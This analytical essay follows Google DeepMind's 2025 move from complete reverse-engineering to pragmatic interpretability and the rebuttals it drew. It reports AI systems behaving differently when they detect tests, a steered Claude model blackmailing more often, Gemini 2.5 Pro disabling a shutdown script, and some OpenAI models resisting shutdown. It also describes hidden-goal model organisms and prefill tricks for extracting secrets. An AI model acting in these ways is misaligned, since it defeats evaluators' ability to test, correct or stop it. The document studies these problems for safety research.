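The interview was not yet a deprioritization announcement, because Nanda had described a change in his beliefs but had not said what his team would do less of.

### From reverse-engineering to pragmatism

At the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering, or turning a network's weights into a description of its workings that people can follow. The team said it would now choose problems that matter for whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well, favor those where its members have an advantage, and measure progress with tasks.

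The team used "North Star" for a goal worth reaching, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Researchers can't work on future models, so they also need a "proxy task" that they can measure on an existing model. For this goal, the task could be to suppress the difference in a model that already behaves differently when tested. The team acknowledged that a proxy task is extremely similar to a downstream task, but preferred the word "proxy" as a reminder that the task isn't the real goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would score perfectly on a badly chosen test but miss strategic deception.

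Part of the case for the change was disappointment, both with the team's own ambitious work and with other people's. The team listed several obstacles to complete reverse-engineering:

- Models pack more concepts into their activations than they have neurons, a phenomenon called superposition, and sometimes spread them over several layers.
- SAEs and related methods leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones had left over.
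- When researchers disable one part of a model to see what it does, other parts compensate, which muddies the result.
- Newer models write long chains of reasoning, pick words partly at random and use outside tools, so explaining one pass through the network explains little of what they do.
- Nobody has found a way of building inherently interpretable models that looks cheap enough for the most capable systems.

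The DeepMind team suspected that networks contain some legible structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that interpretability's successes had all come from the legible part. Hendrycks and Hiscott had made a similar point in May to argue for cutting the field's resources. The DeepMind team instead decided it could accept incomplete understanding, and either ignore the messy part or try to limit the harm it can do.

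The team also cited new opportunities. Models had begun to show behavior worth investigating, including signs of scheming and of noticing when they were being tested. Researchers had also become better at training "model organisms", models with a deliberately implanted problem such as a hidden goal, which let them check their conclusions against a known answer. The team thought its best argument was that the new approach seemed to be working.

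### What the team said it had learned from SAEs

The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" while researching SAEs in 2024. It had measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given sparsity, and several new designs improved that score. An SAE with no error would be wonderful but unrealistic, and nobody could tell what a smaller error enabled an SAE to do. The team felt that it learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable.

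Nanda (2025) was blunter in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from about the same time. He called the scores "pretty mediocre metrics" and said the useful change had been to ask what people could do with SAEs. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of, but simple methods beat them when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

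The written post included a counterexample from Nguyen and others, who had found that SAEs seemed better for classifiers that detect personal information, although even there the SAE did worse on English-only data.

The first six months may have been somewhat less wasteful than the team now believes. Researchers had to train good SAEs and check that they still worked on large models before anyone could test them on harmful prompts or unlearning. The lesson that the scores were not very informative is more convincing for the later work of raising them slightly. The frozen baselines of 2026 support this lesson because they nearly matched trained SAEs on several scores.

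The December post also gave a slightly different reason for the March decision. In March the team said it was cutting back because SAEs were unlikely to be a game changer soon, and it separately guessed that the field was over-invested in them. In December it wrote that it had deprioritized SAE research because SAEs didn't seem useful enough to justify "the field's levels of investment". The field's total investment is a reason for one team to leave only if that team is considering how the whole field should divide its work, which was much more clearly the team's subject in December.

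### Steering a model that notices tests

The team's main example came from another company, Anthropic, which ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0 percent of the time, but this result was misleading because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and choosing the most ethical action when it did.

A small group led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tried to remove that recognition. They took two contrasting prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and recorded the model's activations on each. The difference between the two is a steering vector, which they then subtracted while the model ran:

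v = a(test) − a(real user)

a′ = a − c × v

Here *a* is the model's activation at some point, *a′* is its replacement, and *c* sets the strength of the change. When the researchers subtracted the vector, the model showed misaligned behavior in about 8 percent of cases.

A single pair of prompts had worked better than SAEs, which the field had spent years on. The DeepMind team acknowledged that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one. It also thought interpretability researchers were the right people to do this work, even though the result was an application that explained little about the model. Better test data, the obvious alternative, may not work for long. Realistic tests are hard to write, partly because a model can recognize text that another AI wrote.

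Steering only partly suppressed the awareness, which would make the 8 percent figure too low. The vector might also contain something related to misbehavior itself, which would make the figure too high. The team raised this possibility but thought it unlikely. It also wrote that its case did not depend on this one example, since its confidence came from many projects.

The example complicates the team's argument in another way. According to Lindsey's account in the post, the work started when he wondered what would happen if he steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model then blackmailed more often. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without having this effect, so the researchers had to explore further. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking results but not for guiding research. The post's best example of pragmatic work was therefore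 closer to curiosity-driven research with a test at the end. The team's framework allows this but recommends limits, typically two weeks of exploration before looking for a task that confirms the finding. The team thought Lindsey's group could relax those limits because of the group's research taste and early access to new models.

A second example shows how far from its origins the team was willing to go. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a test environment when a message told it that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems took priority. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They had needed no access to the model's internals, and they stopped there. (The organization Palisade later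 found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted with this instruction.)

### March and December compared

| Part | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Less fundamental SAE research | No longer aiming for complete reverse-engineering; choosing problems for their importance to AGI safety and trying the simplest methods first |
| Evidence | The probing test, other groups' studies, defects in dictionaries, few successes | Slow progress on ambitious work, the SAE experience, successes with simple methods |
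| Scope | The team's own effort, for the moment | The team's own effort, with no time limit, and a call for others to join |
| Reason for the group's own choice | SAEs unlikely to be a game changer; three new directions in one sentence | A long account of the skills that interpretability researchers can bring to safety problems |
| Reopening conditions | An important and tractable direction, or significant progress on core problems | None stated |

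The team's reason for its choice, the least developed part of the March post, is the most detailed part of this one. The team gave less detail than in March about what would lead it to resume the work. The closest it came to stating a condition was saying that it would be delighted if reverse-engineering produced a complex method that verifiably worked on an important task, but it did not promise to return to reverse-engineering if that happened.

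In March the team had said it was not telling anyone else to stop. In December it asked researchers who share its goals, in companies and universities, to follow its example. It said complete reverse-engineering was "one bet among several" and should continue, but that the next researcher deciding what to do would probably achieve more with pragmatic work. Team members disagreed about how much effort curiosity-driven science deserves, but agreed that some fraction of the field should do it.

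That advice is right only up to a point, which depends on how many people already work on each direction, as in the invented example of 100 researchers and two directions. When the team considered the objection that reverse-engineering might not be overcrowded, it answered, "we find it pretty hard to tell". Its impression was that most people in the field prefer curiosity-driven basic science, a broader category than reverse-engineering. The advice may be right, but the team had no estimate of how many people should move.

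It also wanted others to judge ambitious research by how much it helps on tasks, the standard it uses for its own work, and expected this to be controversial. A researcher who accepts that standard has conceded much of the argument, because ambitious work is a bet that understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can yet test.

The newsletter's claim that DeepMind was deprioritizing mechanistic interpretability, which was false in May, was closer to the truth by December. The team said the work it now proposed wasn't really mechanistic interpretability. It had once wanted work that was both mechanistic and aimed at understanding, and now accepted either. Still, it had widened its subject and was asking more people to use the field's skills.

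### The defense of full understanding

The first long reply came four days later from Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, who stressed that he was speaking only for himself. Gao (2025) argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. He compared testing a model from outside to looking for a software bug by printing a few values at a time. With a debugger, a programmer can see at once which assumptions were wrong, and Gao expected mechanistic understanding to do the same for researchers when two explanations, such as scheming and innocent confusion, predict the same behavior. He also thought a safety method is more likely to keep working on the next generation of models if people know why it works.

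Gao agreed that a field needs feedback, but thought ambitious work already has it. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace its real activity with what the explanation predicts, and see how much worse the model performs. Or they can identify the circuit thought to produce a behavior, disable everything else, and check whether the behavior survives. All existing techniques score zero on the strictest of these tests, so people use weaker ones and try to progress to stricter ones.

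Gao's evidence of progress was a comparison with a well-known 2022 paper on a simple language behavior. The circuit in that paper had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLPs. Gao's group could explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it did so in new models it had trained to be sparse, so the results are not directly comparable. Gao thought the techniques could be extended to existing models. He hoped for a fully interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, but conceded that full understanding might be impossible.

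The DeepMind team's experience with SAEs is a reason to be wary of scores that researchers invent for their own methods. Gao's tests are harder to pass by accident than reconstruction error, because a wrong explanation should visibly damage the model. But it is unclear what someone could do with a circuit that passes, which is the weakness the DeepMind team complained about. Gao could answer that it is too early to ask. He and the DeepMind team disagree about how long a research program may go without a practical result, and neither post has evidence that could settle this.

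One reader doubted that Gao's goal made sense. The reader wrote that an AI system contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind, and that answering even one question about the system requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere. If Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable, it is unclear why he calls the program ambitious. The same reader still wanted most of the research Gao favored to continue. Another reader gave a better argument for that research. If developers use a signal inside the model to catch bad behavior and then optimize against that signal, they encourage the model to hide the behavior. Deeper understanding might let them correct the cause instead.

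A third position followed within two weeks. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published in December partly in response to both posts, credited the pragmatists with testing ideas against real behavior but argued that each side had missed something important.

### The defense of curiosity

The longest criticism under the December post came from a commenter whom others in the thread call Richard, almost certainly the researcher Richard Ngo. He distrusted the kind of reasoning behind the decision, which involved planning how research will have an impact, looking for comparative advantage, and wanting results within ten years. He expected it to steer people away from the most important discoveries, whose uses are nearly impossible to foresee. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories.

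The commenter also complained that much of AI safety had "given up" on solving the problem at its root. Rohin, almost certainly Rohin Shah, replied that some people really do believe that modest steps can reduce the risk substantially. The team had thanked Shah for being right about many of its points well before it was. Richard then separated three kinds of work: work that pays off mainly in politics, engineering that makes models safer without a deep theory, and science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He put ambitious interpretability in the last group. He thought pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering but could drift towards producing evidence to convince politicians and company leaders.

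Rohin and Richard never resolved their central disagreement about whether engineering of this kind reduces risk on average. Rohin thought that it clearly does. Richard thought that it could as easily do harm, and that interpretability and agent foundations were about the only areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good. Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for his side, because people remember them for their success and forget the equally curious people who found nothing. The DeepMind team acknowledged in the post that undirected science might produce the biggest breakthroughs, but wrote that the difficulty lies in "figuring out which ideas are the great ones".

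David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, gave his answer at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600, when craftsmen had turned from art to making spectacles, which were very useful. Galileo ground the same glass into better lenses, persuaded the Venetian senate that they were useful for spotting distant ships, and then pointed his telescope at the sky, where there was nothing practical to see. Bau argues that AI is the first example of thinking besides our own that people have been able to take apart, and that they should study it even where there is no practical reason to.

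A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he had long wrestled with the great questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the passage. His revised position is closer to the DeepMind team's than the titles suggest, because the team also recommends exploring where important things are likely to turn up. Like the team, Bau admires the AlphaZero chess study, which he called very important. He also commented on drafts of the December post.

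They still differ on how soon researchers must justify work driven by curiosity. In the interview, Nanda used a paper from Bau's group to show why he wants tests. The researchers had edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave train directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. Later work found that if someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. The edit had probably added a very strong new record without removing the old one. Nanda thought the paper valuable, and he argued that several explanations often fit the same result. That is a good reason to make scientists test their explanations, but it doesn't show that they should drop a question when they can't find a test within a few weeks.

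A reader who supported the turn to tasks had a more technical worry, that current models are poor stand-ins for future ones. For instance, researchers can sometimes extract a secret by forcing a model to begin its reply with words like "My secret plan is", but this may work only because current models aren't watching for it. The reader preferred to build model organisms that know about the trick. A commenter, apparently Nanda, replied that this was reasonable for testing one specific thing, but doubted that open-ended exploration of an artificial model would reveal much about real ones. The reader basically agreed.

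### Two scoreboards

The most pointed criticism from 2026 is *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by a blogger who gives only the first name yogesh. In yogesh's view, interpretability research can be judged by whether researchers learned something real about a model and by whether some useful number improved. Pragmatic interpretability tries to meet both standards. But using a model's internals takes extra work, and the results compete with simpler methods that skip it. According to yogesh, whatever beats those methods survives whether or not anyone understood more, so in time only improving the number counts.

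The essay's example is natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic announced in May 2026. The method trains a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic's researchers warned that the describing model might make its own inferences and report structure that isn't there. They also could not tell which part of an activation had produced which part of a description. In yogesh's view, the method may therefore fail both to provide understanding and to work as a safety tool. But the limitations of one method don't show that pragmatic standards caused them, since a researcher with no interest in downstream tasks might have built the same method.

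The DeepMind team had partly anticipated the objection. It distinguished projects that contribute a method, which must beat simple baselines, from projects that contribute an understanding of some behavior, which need only make a surprising prediction that comes true. A task can also be about understanding, such as finding a hidden goal. But the team admitted that most of the safety value in its field comes from methods, because insights about today's models seldom carry over directly, so yogesh is probably right about which standard will dominate. Whether that is a loss depends on whether one agrees with Gao or with the team.

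### Whether announcing has become a norm

If a practice is a norm, people expect it and notice when someone fails to follow it. A reader of the December post, apparently Dan Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for writing it and added, "Most people pivot quietly." People don't usually give thanks for something they take for granted. (The thanks came with criticism. The commenter said that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah.)

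This is one reader's impression, and an exact count would require going through the posts, newsletters and job notices of every alignment group. That search might well find announcements by Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, FAR.AI or university labs that drew little attention. But the two prominent statements in late 2025 about giving up a direction came from the team that had already made one in March. They don't establish a norm among alignment groups, particularly since that team has an established series for informal updates and a leader who likes to explain himself in public.

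Other contributions to the debate resemble announcements but are not. Gao's post explains why he is continuing with a direction that others have left. Nanda said in the interview that unlearning researchers should give up and rename their subject "knowledge suppression", but he was judging the work as an outsider, since unlearning was not his team's main program. Another commenter under the December post had announced a personal move "from mechanistic to prosaic interpretability" almost a year earlier. Judged by the five parts, that announcement contained a decision and a reason, but the commenter admitted having struggled to make the case concrete beyond a sense that ambitious interpretability wasn't working out. It covered one person's work, so no team's plans depended on it.

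Unannounced changes are harder to identify, because a group can take up a new method without dropping the old one. Anthropic's researchers used a simple steering vector on Sonnet 4.5 and later released natural language autoencoders. Neither shows that they put less effort into dictionary learning, and Gao still counted Anthropic's circuit tracing among the live ambitious approaches. Gemma Scope 2 came out less than three weeks after the December post and could have misled anyone who judged the DeepMind team's priorities by its releases alone.

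Richard's comment contains another practical argument for announcing. He thought that the older generation of alignment researchers, such as those at MIRI, had also largely given up, but that they "at least know what they've given up on". He feared that the next generation would abandon the attempt to understand intelligence without ever learning that anyone had made it. Unlike a silent pivot, a written statement leaves newcomers a record of the goal and of why people stopped pursuing it. The DeepMind team's post provides such a record reasonably well for complete reverse-engineering.

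There are reasons not to require such announcements. When leading groups make them, they can push a field toward a single approach. One commenter on Gao's post thought it very good that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, and hoped that people would diversify. In this case openness helped, because one company's statement prompted a defense of the other approach within days. An announcement by a smaller group, or by one without a rival willing to reply, might just lead the remaining researchers to leave the direction.

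A duty to announce would also need a threshold. The DeepMind team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if it shows no early promise. A team that works this way will drop many directions in a year, and writing a careful statement about each would take more work than some of the projects did. For most of them, a line or two in a regular bulletin would be enough. It seems reasonable to expect a full announcement when a group has persuaded others to work on something, for example by releasing tools for it or supervising students on it, and then decides to do less. By that standard, Google DeepMind owed the field an explanation about SAEs, while a group that dropped a single unpublished experiment would not owe one.

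The December post recommends that other researchers choose their problems differently and test their ideas on real tasks, but it doesn't address whether they should tell anyone what they have stopped doing.
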